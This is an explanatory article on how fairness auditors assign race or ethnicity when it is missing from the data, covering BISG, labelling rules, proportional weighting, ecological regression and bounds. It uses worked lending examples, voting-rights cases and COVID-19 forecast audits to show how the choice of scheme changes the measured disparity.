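# Assigning race or ethnicity to areas and records that lack it, and what the choice of scheme does to fairness audits

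## Why race is missing from the data and how auditors fill the gap

A fairness audit compares how a decision system, such as a credit model or a disease forecast, treats people of different racial or ethnic groups. The auditor needs to know what the system did and which group each affected person or place belongs to, but in the United States the group is often missing from the data. Auditors then assign race or ethnicity based on the census composition of an area or on people's surnames and addresses. Different assignment rules can lead auditors to different conclusions about the same system.

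In *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe how they faced this problem at LinkedIn when auditing the company's own AI. To find out whether a classifier raises false alarms more often for one group than for another, an auditor needs the classifier's output, the correct answer and the member's race. LinkedIn had race and ethnicity data for about 6% of its US members, who had provided it in a voluntary survey. Because members chose whether to answer, the 6% may not resemble the rest, and the team did not believe that statistical corrections could fix this well enough to guide decisions. The team also considered inferring race from the affiliations that members express, but rejected this partly because affiliations are unreliable evidence and partly because it did not want to "assign" a race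 to anybody. It instead estimated probabilities of race and ethnicity from surnames and ZIP codes.

Race data can be missing because of self-selection or because the law restricts its collection. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, sex, religion or national origin, with exceptions such as a lender's test of its own practices, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from the FDIC, a US bank regulator. Mortgages are a large exception, because lenders must collect race for them. For car loans and credit cards, lenders are liable for racial discrimination even though they generally may not record an applicant's race.

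In other cases, nobody collected data on race. The Internal Revenue Service does not ask taxpayers for their race, and the county COVID-19 case totals that forecasters use are not broken down by race. In health records, race is often recorded late or for only some patients.

### Areas without groups and people without groups

Missing race data poses two different problems, depending on what the auditor has. An auditor may have only area-level data, such as a county health department's total case count with no breakdown by race. The auditor can look up that the county is 30% Black, but not how many of the cases were Black residents, and there are no individual records to label. Statisticians call estimating group figures from such totals ecological inference.

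The gap is easier to fill when the data lacks only race, as when a lender or tax authority has a record of each person's outcome, name and address. The name narrows the possibilities, and the auditor can test a method for guessing race on another file in which people stated their own.

In both situations, auditors usually measure a *disparity*, the difference between two groups' average outcomes. If a lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White ones, the disparity is 10 percentage points. (Some audits report the ratio, here 1.5.) For a system that makes predictions, auditors may instead check for *error parity*, which requires prediction errors to have the same distribution in each group. A forecast that typically misses by 5% for one group and by 15% for another fails this check, even if its overall average error is small.

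When the data do not link outcomes to racial or ethnic groups, auditors need an *assignment scheme*, a rule that makes the link. The crudest scheme for areas is the *majority label*, which assigns an area and its whole outcome to the group that makes up more than half of its population. A county that is 45% White, 35% Hispanic and 20% Black has no majority and gets no label. The *plurality label* goes to the largest group whatever its share, so the same county counts as White, although most of its residents are not.

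*Composition regression*, also called ecological regression, does not require assigning a race or ethnicity to each area. The auditor regresses the areas' outcomes on the groups' population shares and interprets the coefficients as group differences. The model treats an area's average outcome as the sum, over groups, of each group's share times its average outcome. That holds only if a group's average does not vary with the make-up of the area. If Black residents of mostly Black counties fare worse than Black residents of mostly White counties, the coefficient combines differences between groups with differences between places. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, warn that ecological inference in general relies on strong assumptions that are difficult to verify.

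*Proportional weighting* works for areas and for people alike. Each unit counts towards every group in proportion to the group's share of the area, or to the probability that the person belongs to it. For a group r, with p the probability and y the outcome of each person i, the estimate is

average for r = Σ pᵢᵣ yᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢᵣ

Auditors who want one label per person can use one of two common rules. The *highest-probability rule* assigns each person to their most probable group, however narrow the lead. The *threshold rule* assigns a label only when that probability exceeds a chosen cut-off, such as 80%, and drops everyone else from the audit.

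Auditors can also report *bounds*, the lowest and highest disparity that the data allow, instead of a single figure. Suppose an area has 50 Black and 50 White applicants and 20 refusals, with no record of who was refused. The refusals could all have gone to Black applicants or all to White ones, so the gap in refusal rates could be as large as 40 percentage points in either direction. Bounds this wide are not very informative, but they assume nothing beyond the totals. Proxies such as names and addresses can narrow the bounds, but seldom to a single figure. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Kallus and colleagues that proxies alone generally do not determine the disparity.

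### From a surname and an address to a probability

A *proxy* is an observed feature that an auditor uses to estimate race. In the United States, auditors usually use surnames and addresses, because both tend to differ between racial and ethnic groups. The standard way to combine them is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers introduced it in 2008, and financial regulators later adopted it.

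It follows from Bayes' rule. Write r for a group, s for a surname and g for a place such as a census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(r | s, g) = P(r, s, g) ÷ P(s, g)

and the numerator splits into three factors:

P(r, s, g) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)

The Census Bureau publishes tables of race by surname, which supply P(r | s). The last factor is the trouble. It is, for example, the fraction of all Black Americans called Washington who live in one particular tract, and no public table gives it. BISG substitutes P(g | r), the fraction of all Black Americans who live in that tract, which census counts do supply. The substitution is legitimate if surname and location are independent given race, meaning that once a person's race is fixed, the surname carries no further information about where the person lives. P(s) then appears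 in every term and cancels, which leaves

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

with the sum running over all groups r′.

Suppose that a person has a surname whose holders are 40% Black and 60% White, and lives in a tract that holds 0.004% of the country's Black population and 0.001% of its White population. The product for Black is 0.40 × 0.00004 = 0.000016, and for White it is 0.60 × 0.00001 = 0.000006. The two add up to 0.000022, so the probability that this person is Black is 16/22, or about 73%, although White would have been the better guess from the surname alone.

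The tract percentages give the share of each national group that lives in the tract, not the tract's own make-up. The country has nearly five times as many White as Black residents, so if only these two groups live in the tract, it has somewhat more White residents than Black. An auditor using the majority label would call the whole tract White, while BISG gives this resident a 0.73 probability of being Black. The highest-probability rule classifies the person as Black, the threshold rule with an 80% cut-off discards the record, and proportional weighting counts 0.73 of the person towards the Black average and 0.27 towards the White one.

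Location can outweigh a name in estimates of ethnicity. In a table of mock estimates, Badrinarayanan and colleagues give someone named Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code an 89% probability of being Hispanic.

A later variant, BIFSG, adds first names by multiplying each group's product by P(f | r), the share of the group that bears the first name f, on the further assumption that first names are independent of surname and place given race:

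P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) P(f | r) P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) P(f | r′) P(g | r′)

The independence assumption is false, partly because relatives often live near each other. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point to Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. The official category "Asian" covers both. For a Fort Lee resident called Park, a surname that Koreans share with some families of English descent, the formula uses the fraction of all Asian Americans who live in Fort Lee. It should use the fraction of Asian Americans called Park who live there, which is larger, so it underestimates the probability that the resident is Asian.

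Greengard and Gelman measured BISG's errors on the voter registration lists of Florida and North Carolina, two of the few states whose lists include self-reported race. They computed BISG's inputs from the same voters they tested it on, so outdated or mismatched census tables could not have caused the errors. In Florida, BISG still undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. To correct the estimates, they used raking, which adjusts them until the totals match known figures for each state. In a separate test with census inputs, raking cut the average error in the estimated size of Florida's racial and ethnic groups in 2020 from 10% to 4%.

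For ordinary users of BISG, the census tables may also fail to describe the people in the audit, a problem this experiment removed by design. McCartan and colleagues note that the census undercounts minorities, the Census Bureau adds noise to protect privacy, and people move. Applicants for a particular loan or members of a professional network are also not a random sample of their neighbourhoods.

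### What counts as the right answer

Measuring BISG's error rate requires a correct answer to compare its predictions with. This *benchmark race* is nearly always self-reported race. A practical reason is that the census tables behind BISG consist largely of people's own answers, so, strictly speaking, BISG predicts how a person would report their race on a form.

Federal policy has also come to favour self-report. The first government-wide standard, in 1977, told agencies to classify people of mixed background by how others saw them, using the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method, except where observation is more practical.

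An observer's judgment of race is still useful in some audits. Airbnb set up a project to measure whether hosts accept guests at different rates according to *perceived* race. A host reacts to a name and perhaps a photograph, and does not see how the guest identified on a census form. For detecting discrimination by hosts, an outsider's impression may therefore be a better benchmark than self-report, and a proxy that disagrees with self-report is not necessarily wrong.

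Self-reported race also depends on which categories the form offers. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing. Many people therefore changed category even though nothing about them had changed, and a proxy that matched the 2010 answers would have looked less accurate against the 2020 answers.

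Another such shift began in March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the 1997 standard. The old forms asked first whether a person was Hispanic and then, separately, for a race. The new standard merges the two questions and adds a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the old standard classed as White. OMB made the changes partly because Hispanic and Middle Eastern respondents kept choosing "some other race". Auditors may see both the White and Hispanic counts move, because people who had to choose a race alongside their ethnicity can now answer only "Hispanic". Auditors also cannot use BISG with older surname tables to identify people as Middle Eastern or North African, because those tables lack the category.

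It is unclear when the new categories will reach the tables that auditors use. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) has given agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans and until 2029 to comply fully. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Census Bureau reversed its timetable and said it would keep the 1997 categories in the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey. In September the Bureau proposed to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The yearly survey would still ask about them, and the Bureau could fill in the rest from government records. It has not explained how it would produce detailed counts that way, or whether records would replace people's own answers. If the proposal goes through, the neighbourhood tables that auditors use to infer race may themselves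 be partly inferred. The next formal step is a report to Congress on the census topics, due by 1 April 2027 according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

### The objection to guessing, and how far the reply goes

Civil rights advocates object to the census proposal because it would let the government, rather than people themselves, determine their race. The same complaint applies to auditors. They may assign a race to someone who never stated one, or the wrong race to someone whose own answer the surname tables make improbable, and that person usually never learns of it. This misrecognition wrongs people even if no bad decision follows from the label. The errors also fall unevenly, as the undercounts in Florida show. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, added estimated race to a national sample of credit bureau records and concluded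 that the practice can harm Black people, Indigenous people and other people of color if analysts ignore equity. It recommends checks before, during and after the estimation, and abandoning the estimation when the remaining risk is too high.

Defenders of proxies reply that an audit needs only group averages, which proportional weighting produces without labelling anyone. LinkedIn built its system on this idea. When a test runs, the system computes each member's probabilities, encrypts them, adds them to group totals and then deletes them, keeping only the totals. Members can opt out. The designers rejected an earlier version partly because it would have stored deliberately false data about some members to protect privacy.

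This seems largely to answer the worry about files full of wrong labels. It does less for people who object to anyone estimating their race, because the system still makes an estimate, even if it exists only briefly. The opt-out is meant for them, but if many of them use it, the audit will have some of the same self-selection that spoiled the survey.

The statistical limits are more serious. Proportional weighting can hide a disparity even when every probability is correct. Suppose eleven loan applicants share the surname and tract of the worked case, and eight are Black and three White, in line with the 73% probability. The lender refuses four of the Black applicants and none of the White ones, so the true refusal rates are 50% and zero. Because all eleven have the same probabilities, proportional weighting divides the four refusals between the groups in the same proportion as the applicants,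 which gives both groups a refusal rate of 36%.

McCartan and colleagues restate a theorem of Chen and colleagues from 2019 that gives the size of the error in the two-group case. With a very large sample, the weighted average for group r misses the truth by

− E[Cov(Y, R | G, S)] ÷ P(R = r)

where Y is the outcome, R equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and the covariance is taken among people who share a place G and a surname S (and any other characteristics that the auditor has included). In the example this comes to about minus 14 points, exactly the distance from 50% down to 36%. Proportional weighting is therefore safe only when race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same name in the same place. If one group does worse than the other in every such cell, the method always understates the gap. That is an uncomfortable property in a tool for detecting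 discrimination, because a lender who treats neighbours differently by race creates precisely the kind of difference that the weights cannot register.

The loss can be large in real data. In North Carolina, where estimates can be checked against voters' stated race, McCartan and colleagues found that Black voters were 54.6 points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. The most popular estimator that uses BISG alone put the gap at 24.1 points. Their own method, which also leaves individuals unlabelled, put it at 48.5. The improvement depends on a different assumption, that surnames have no further relationship to the outcome once race, place and the other recorded characteristics are fixed. This is plausible for party registration, but less so where a decision-maker reacts to the names themselves.

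Some uses of an audit also require labels. Xin and colleagues study a type of regression test that needs one racial category for each person. Such tests are common in fair lending and are now under consideration for insurance. Labels are also needed when a regulator finds that a lender overcharged Black borrowers and wants the money returned. Group averages can set the total, but someone still has to decide which borrowers to repay.

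## How the scheme changes the answer: a worked example

The assignment schemes can give widely different results even for a town with only two neighbourhoods, such as the one in *Fairness Under Unawareness* by Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019). Each neighbourhood has 100 loan applicants. In the high-income one, 70 belong to group a, the advantaged group, and 30 to group b. In the low-income one, 30 belong to group a and 70 to group b. The auditor knows these numbers and how many loans the lender approved in each neighbourhood, but not which applicants belong to which group.

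Chen and colleagues describe two lenders. The first approves everybody in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one, whatever their race. The second favours group b by 10 points in each neighbourhood but still approves far more people in the high-income one. A third lender, which is not in their paper, favours group a by 10 points instead.

| Lender | High-income, group a (70 people) | High-income, group b (30) | Low-income, group a (30) | Low-income, group b (70) | Loans in high-income area | Loans in low-income area |
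|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Favours b | 70% | 80% | 20% | 30% | 73 | 27 |
| Favours a | 80% | 70% | 30% | 20% | 77 | 23 |

The auditor sees only the last two columns, but the whole table shows the true gaps. The lender that favours b approves 49 + 6 = 55 of the 100 applicants in group a and 24 + 21 = 45 of the 100 in group b. Group a is 10 points ahead overall even though it is 10 points behind in both neighbourhoods, because most of its applicants live in the neighbourhood with the higher approval rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

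The next table gives the gap an auditor would report under each scheme. The gap is group a's approval rate minus group b's, in percentage points.

| Scheme | Race-blind | Favours b | Favours a |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Proportional weighting | 40 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| Majority label | 100 | 46 | 54 |
| Threshold rule, 75% cut-off | nobody labelled | nobody labelled | nobody labelled |
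| Composition regression | 250 | 115 | 135 |
| Bounds | 40 to 40 | −14 to 94 | −6 to 86 |

In this town, the plurality label, the highest-probability rule and a threshold rule with a 50% cut-off all give the same results as the majority label.

An auditor who used proportional weighting could barely tell the second and third lenders apart. The estimated gaps are 18.4 and 21.6 points, but the true gaps are 10 and 30 points, and the lenders favour opposite groups.

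Each scheme that returns a single number multiplies the difference between the two neighbourhoods' approval rates by a constant. That difference is 100 points for the first lender, 46 for the second and 54 for the third. The majority label reports it unchanged. Group a's share differs by 40 percentage points between the neighbourhoods, so proportional weighting multiplies the difference by 0.4 and composition regression divides it by 0.4. The true gap is 40% of the difference for the first lender, 22% for the second and 56% for the third, so no single constant could be right for all three.

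### Labels exaggerate the gap

Under the majority label, the auditor counts all 100 people in the high-income neighbourhood as group a. With the race-blind lender, the label moves 30 successful applicants from group b into group a and 30 rejected applicants from group a into group b. Group a's approval rate rises from 70% to 100%, group b's falls from 30% to zero, and the gap grows from 40 points to 100.

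The labels are right for 70% of people, but the mislabelled 30% are not a random sample of their groups. Those in group b are the members who live in the richer area and get loans. With the second lender, there is a further error, because the mislabelled members of group b get loans even more often than their neighbours in group a. Chen and colleagues separate these two sources of error algebraically and find that threshold rules usually exaggerate gaps in real mortgage data too.

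A stricter cut-off does not help here. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood has a 70% probability of belonging to group a, and everyone in the low-income one has a 70% probability of belonging to group b. With a cut-off of 75%, the auditor drops all 200 applicants and has no estimate. If the cut-off is 69%, everyone gets a label again and the exaggerated gaps return.

### Weighting leaves out differences between neighbours

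Proportional weighting gives the right answer for the race-blind lender. Each of the 100 loans in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 loans to group a and 0.3 to group b, and the lender did make 70 of them to group a and 30 to group b. For the second lender, the same calculation gives group a an estimated approval rate of 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59.2%, when the true rate is 55%. The estimate for group b is 40.8%, when the true rate is 45%.

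The bias formula from the previous section accounts for these errors exactly, and the proof that Chen and colleagues give is short. With R for membership and Y for the outcome, as before, and N for the neighbourhood, the group's true average is E[RY] ÷ P(R = 1). Under proportional weighting, the auditor replaces each person's R with the group's share of the neighbourhood, so the estimate tends to E[E(R | N) E(Y | N)] ÷ P(R = 1). Subtracting the true average from the estimate leaves

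bias = − E[Cov(R, Y | N)] ÷ P(R = 1)

because the covariance within a neighbourhood is, by definition, E(RY | N) − E(R | N) E(Y | N).

With two groups, the covariance within a neighbourhood equals the product of the two groups' shares times the difference between their approval rates. For group a and the second lender, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−10) = −2.1 points in both the high-income and low-income neighbourhoods. Group a makes up half of all applicants, so the bias is 2.1 ÷ 0.5 = 4.2 points upwards, and the group's approval rate is estimated at 59.2% instead of 55%. Group b's bias is 4.2 points downwards. Together the two biases add 8.4 points to the true gap of 10. For the third lender all the signs are reversed, so the estimate is 8.4 points below the true gap of 30.

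Weighting can therefore also overstate a gap. This happens when a group does worse overall but better than its neighbours, as group b does with the second lender.

The error also depends on how mixed the areas are, because the product of the shares is largest in an evenly divided area and zero in a fully segregated one. Larger areas are often more mixed. If the auditor had only one total for the whole town, group a's share would be 50% and the lender would have approved half of all applicants. Proportional weighting would then estimate a gap of zero for all three lenders.

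### What area totals can settle

Area totals are enough when an outcome is the same for everyone in an area, such as whether a postcode has a bank branch, or a fee that a company sets by postcode alone. Proportional weighting is then exact, provided that the population shares are right, because each resident's outcome is known without knowing their group. The method remains exact when individual outcomes differ, as long as the groups' averages are equal within each area.

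If the groups' averages differ within areas, an auditor cannot work out the gap from the totals, and usually cannot tell from them whether the averages differ. For example, a lender that approved both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood could have made the same 73 and 27 loans as the lender that favours b, but its true gap would have been 18.4 points.

In 1953 the sociologists Duncan and Davis proposed reporting the full range of values consistent with the totals. The second lender made 73 loans in the high-income neighbourhood, where only 30 applicants belong to group b, so at least 43 loans went to group a. Group a has 70 applicants there, so it received at most 70. In the low-income neighbourhood, group a could have received any number of the 27 loans. Group a therefore received between 43 and 97 loans in total, and group b received the other 3 to 57. The gap lies between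 −14 and 94 points.

In general, if a group makes up a share x of an area and the area's approval rate is y, the group's own approval rate there lies between

max(0, (y − (1 − x)) ÷ x) and min(1, y ÷ x)

These bounds are tight only if the areas are nearly segregated or the outcomes nearly unanimous. The race-blind lender approves everybody in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so its bounds shrink to the true gap of 40. For both of the other lenders, the interval includes zero, so the auditor cannot even conclude that group a has the higher approval rate. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025) write in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* that the intervals for different groups almost always overlap in practice.

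### Regression and the ecological fallacy

In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to show how wrong conclusions about people can be when they are drawn from data about places. Across the country's nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between race and illiteracy was only 0.203. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.)

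In Robinson's other example, the regional correlation has the opposite sign from the individual one. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with about 3% of people born in the United States, which gives a correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across the nine divisions, the correlation was −0.619. An analyst with only the regional figures would have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than the native-born. This can happen when immigrants settle mainly in regions where most of the native-born can read.

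The correlation for race also depended on the size of the areas. It dropped from 0.946 to 0.773 when Robinson used the 48 states instead of the nine divisions, although the people were the same. He explained that the general problem arises because a region's totals for race and for literacy are compatible with many different numbers of illiterate Black residents. Researchers now call the mistake of inferring individual relationships from area data the *ecological fallacy*.

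Robinson thought that correlations across areas could not stand in for correlations across people. Three years later the statistician Leo Goodman described a condition under which area data do reveal group averages, and the method that follows from it is composition regression. It starts from an identity. If group a makes up a share x of an area, the area's approval rate is

Y = xA + (1 − x)B

where A and B are the two groups' approval rates in that area. This always holds, but it is one equation with two unknowns, and every further area brings two more. Composition regression removes the difficulty by using the same A and B for all areas, which is safe only if any variation in the rates has nothing to do with the areas' composition.

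For the lender that favours b, the two neighbourhoods give

73 = 0.7A + 0.3B
27 = 0.3A + 0.7B

The solution is A = 107.5% and B = −7.5%, a gap of 115 points. No lender can approve 107.5% of a group.

The assumption fails because both groups' approval rates are 50 points higher in the high-income neighbourhood. The overall approval rate there is only 46 points higher, because fewer members of the favoured group b live there, which lowers the rate by 4 points. The model has no term for a neighbourhood effect, so the auditor attributes all 46 points to a 40-point difference in group a's share.

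An auditor can tell that an impossible estimate is wrong, but a weaker neighbourhood effect can produce an error that nobody would notice. Suppose a race-blind lender approves 52% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 48% in the other. The true gap between the two groups is 1.6 points, but composition regression gives 10, with plausible estimated approval rates of 55% and 45%.

Composition regression can also be right where weighting fails. Consider a lender that approves 60% of group a and 40% of group b wherever they live. It makes 54 loans in one neighbourhood and 46 in the other. Regression recovers the true gap of exactly 20 points, while proportional weighting gives a gap of 3.2 points. An auditor who relied on weighting would miss most of the lender's discrimination against group b.

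*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods cannot both be correct unless the true gap is zero. Weighting requires that, on average, the groups do not fare differently within areas. Regression requires that, on average, members of the same group do not fare differently in areas with a different composition. If both conditions held, neither differences within areas nor differences between them could produce a gap.

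They also show that, with two groups, the estimates always stand in a fixed relationship:

gap from weighting = γ × gap from regression

Here γ is the variance of the group's share across areas divided by the variance of membership across individuals. In the town it is 0.04 ÷ 0.25 = 0.16, and 0.16 × 115 gives 18.4. In a fully segregated town γ would be 1 and the methods would agree. The estimates lie further apart when areas are more mixed, so the result depends more on the auditor's choice of assumption. Elzayn and colleagues add that the weighted estimate always falls within the Duncan–Davis bounds, because equal treatment of neighbours is always possible. Regression estimates often fall outside them.

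### Voters in the South and in Los Angeles

The vote for George Wallace, a segregationist who ran for president in 1968, shows a neighbourhood effect in a real election. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, plot his vote in each county against the county's Black population. He did worse in South Carolina counties with larger Black populations but better in such counties in North Carolina, where a composition regression would suggest that Black voters preferred him. Yet in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they chose Wallace. His support in North Carolina came from White voters, who favoured him more in counties with larger Black populations.

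Composition regression nevertheless became standard evidence in lawsuits under the Voting Rights Act. Plaintiffs who challenge an electoral map generally have to show that a minority votes as a bloc and that the majority votes against its candidates. Because ballots are secret, they have to estimate how each group voted. In a case over Los Angeles County's districts, the plaintiffs' experts used regression to estimate how Hispanic and other residents had voted. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), who were consultants to the county's lawyers, disputed the results in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*.

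Their alternative, the *neighbourhood model*, is proportional weighting applied to precincts, and it assumes that Hispanic and non-Hispanic voters in the same precinct vote alike. They illustrate the difference with a precinct of 50 Hispanic and 450 non-Hispanic registered voters, where a Hispanic candidate for sheriff received 40 votes. Under the neighbourhood model, 4 of those votes came from Hispanic voters and 36 from non-Hispanic voters. The regression applies county-wide rates of 18.4% for Hispanic voters and 7.4% for non-Hispanic voters, which gives 9.2 and 33.3 votes.

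Across the county, the two methods supported opposite conclusions about whether voting was polarised. For one State Assembly candidate, regression estimated support at 231% among Hispanic voters, which is impossible, and 19% among everyone else. The neighbourhood model estimated 39% and 34%. The regression figures suggest extreme polarisation and the neighbourhood model's suggest hardly any, so each side had a method that supported its case.

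Freedman and colleagues did have evidence against the regression's assumption. The share of Hispanic registered voters who were Democrats rose from about 54% in precincts with few Hispanic residents to about 90% in heavily Hispanic ones. Party registration also allowed a direct test, because the true figures were known:

| Share registered as Democrats | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
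| True figure | 66.8% | 53.5% | 13.3 |
| Composition regression | 80.5% | 50.1% | 30.4 |
| Neighbourhood model (proportional weighting) | 61.0% | 54.5% | 6.5 |

The pattern is the same as for the lender that favours group a. Regression more than doubles the true gap and weighting halves it. Weighting came closer here, but it does not do so for every outcome. In the elections where Freedman and colleagues could check the estimates, each method was wrong in some cases. They concluded that surveys of individual voters were a better basis than either model.

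Proportional weighting is often the more sensible choice, but it hides much of the difference between neighbours. A company that discriminates against the group that does worse overall therefore has a reason to prefer it in a fairness audit.

Composition regression often exaggerates gaps. Ansolabehere and Rivers showed in *Bias in Ecological Regression* (1995) that estimates of polarisation tend to be too high when members of a group vote more uniformly in areas where the group is larger, and when the groups differ more in more homogeneous areas. The error is greater for the minority's estimated cohesion than for the majority's. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on election data with known answers and found that all of them tended to overstate racial polarisation, partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods disproportionately influenced the estimates for all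 Black voters.

### Attempts to get more out of the totals

The political scientist Gary King combined regression with bounds in his 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. His model treats each area's pair of group rates as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution, cut off so that every rate falls between 0 and 100%. Each area's totals then set bounds on its possible pairs. This rules out results such as 231% and uses information that ordinary regression ignores.

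In its basic form, King's model still assumes that the groups' rates are unrelated to the composition of the areas, much as Goodman's regression does. Freedman and others published a critical reply in 1998, which McCartan and Kuriwaki cite for the criticism that such methods rest on very strong assumptions that their users rarely see spelled out. Kuriwaki and McCartan count more than twenty sets of researchers who have since proposed further methods or adjustments.

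McCartan and Kuriwaki also tested King's method on 1,000 simulated datasets that followed his model, except that characteristics of the areas affected both their composition and the groups' rates. When the analysis left those characteristics out, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 22% of the time. Including the characteristics raised that figure to 74% and cut the average error by about two thirds, to nearly that of the best method in the test.

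A more promising approach is to compare areas that are alike in other respects. The assumption then becomes that, among areas with the same income, density, age structure and so on, a group's average is unrelated to composition. In the invented town, an auditor would want to compare high-income neighbourhoods with each other, but there is only one neighbourhood of each kind, so no statistical refinement could make that comparison possible.

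McCartan and Kuriwaki built an estimator on this principle and tested it on 1,759 precincts around Miami, where voter files record both race and party. A plain composition regression overestimated the Republican share by 9 points for both White and Hispanic voters, and produced negative shares for Black and Asian voters. Much of the difficulty comes from local differences within groups. Hispanic voters were 40% Republican in tracts where most of them were of Cuban origin and 24% Republican elsewhere. With a full set of area characteristics, including Cuban origin and past election results, the error fell to 0.4 points for Hispanic voters, 2 for White voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters, a small group in Miami, improved by more than 10 points but remained imprecise.

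Few auditors will have such good predictors of the outcome they are studying. Those who doubt that any set of characteristics is sufficient can return to bounds and try to narrow them with weaker assumptions. In *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2020) let each group's rate vary linearly with the area's composition and report a range of possible results. To test the method, they assembled 8,430 datasets with known answers, compared with about a dozen in earlier research. Elzayn and colleagues assume only that differences within and between areas run in the same direction. If they do, the true value lies between the weighting and regression estimates. For county data on COVID-19 vaccination and political party, this interval was about 67% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds.

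Another option is to keep the single estimate and ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn it. McCartan and Kuriwaki did this for air pollution across 31,853 ZIP code areas. They estimated that, among people with household incomes below $20,000, those who are not White breathe air with 2 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than White people do. Leaving out a factor as influential as an area's poverty or education level would probably not reverse this result, but one as influential as geographic location easily could.

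## County forecasts of COVID-19 cases

More than 50 research groups sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public repository that opened in 2020. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used these forecasts in its official communications. Officials who rely on a bad forecast may provide too few hospital beds or issue a stay-at-home order too late. If forecasts are less accurate for some racial or ethnic groups, these harms fall more heavily on those groups.

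Forecasters predicted one total for each county, and the auditors had no county case counts by race to compare with the predictions. They had one error per county and had to decide which group it belonged to. Three audits did this differently. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, divided counties into White and Non-White. Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods on the Fairness of COVID-19*, ran the same analysis with majority labels and with plurality labels. Abrar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Smolyak's, first used labels and a composition regression, then later relied mainly on the regression.

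### How to score a forecast

Gursoy and Kakadiaris score a forecast by its percentage error, (forecast − actual cases) ÷ actual cases. They keep the minus sign when a forecast is too low, because predicting too few cases has different consequences from predicting too many.

The other two audits use *pinball loss*, which scores a range of predictions instead of a single number. Forecasters submit several quantiles for each county. If the 90% quantile is 200 cases, the forecaster sees a 90% chance of 200 cases or fewer. For a quantile level q, a forecast f and an actual count y,

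loss = q × (y − f) if y ≥ f
loss = (1 − q) × (f − y) if y < f

If the county has 250 cases, 50 more than forecast, the loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45. If it has 150, the loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Cases should exceed a 90% quantile one time in ten, so the loss is larger when they do. For the median, q is 0.5 and the loss is half the error in either direction. *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, a later paper by the same group (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), gives the formula in this form. Both older papers print one of its two lines with the wrong sign, presumably an error only in the text.

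The auditors average the pinball loss over the quantiles (seven in the Hub audit, three in Smolyak's) and usually divide it by the county's population. The CDC evaluates the Hub's forecasts of hospitalisations with a closely related measure, the weighted interval score, according to its *Behind the Model*. When the quantiles come in symmetric pairs, as the auditors' do, that score is twice the average pinball loss.

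Pinball loss per resident tends to be high wherever there are many cases. Suppose two counties each have 100,000 people, one with 500 cases in a week and the other with 50, and the median forecast is 20% too low in both. The forecast misses by 100 cases in the first county and by 10 in the second, so the first county's loss is ten times as large even though the percentage error is the same. A group can therefore have a high average loss simply because infections surged where its members live.

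To compare groups, Smolyak and colleagues use the *accuracy equality ratio*. For a group r,

ratio for r = mean loss of the counties labelled r ÷ mean loss of the counties labelled White

A ratio of 1 means the average errors are equal. A ratio of 1.5 means the average error is 50% higher in the group's counties than in White counties. Both averages weight counties equally, so a county with 5,000 residents counts as much as one with 5 million.

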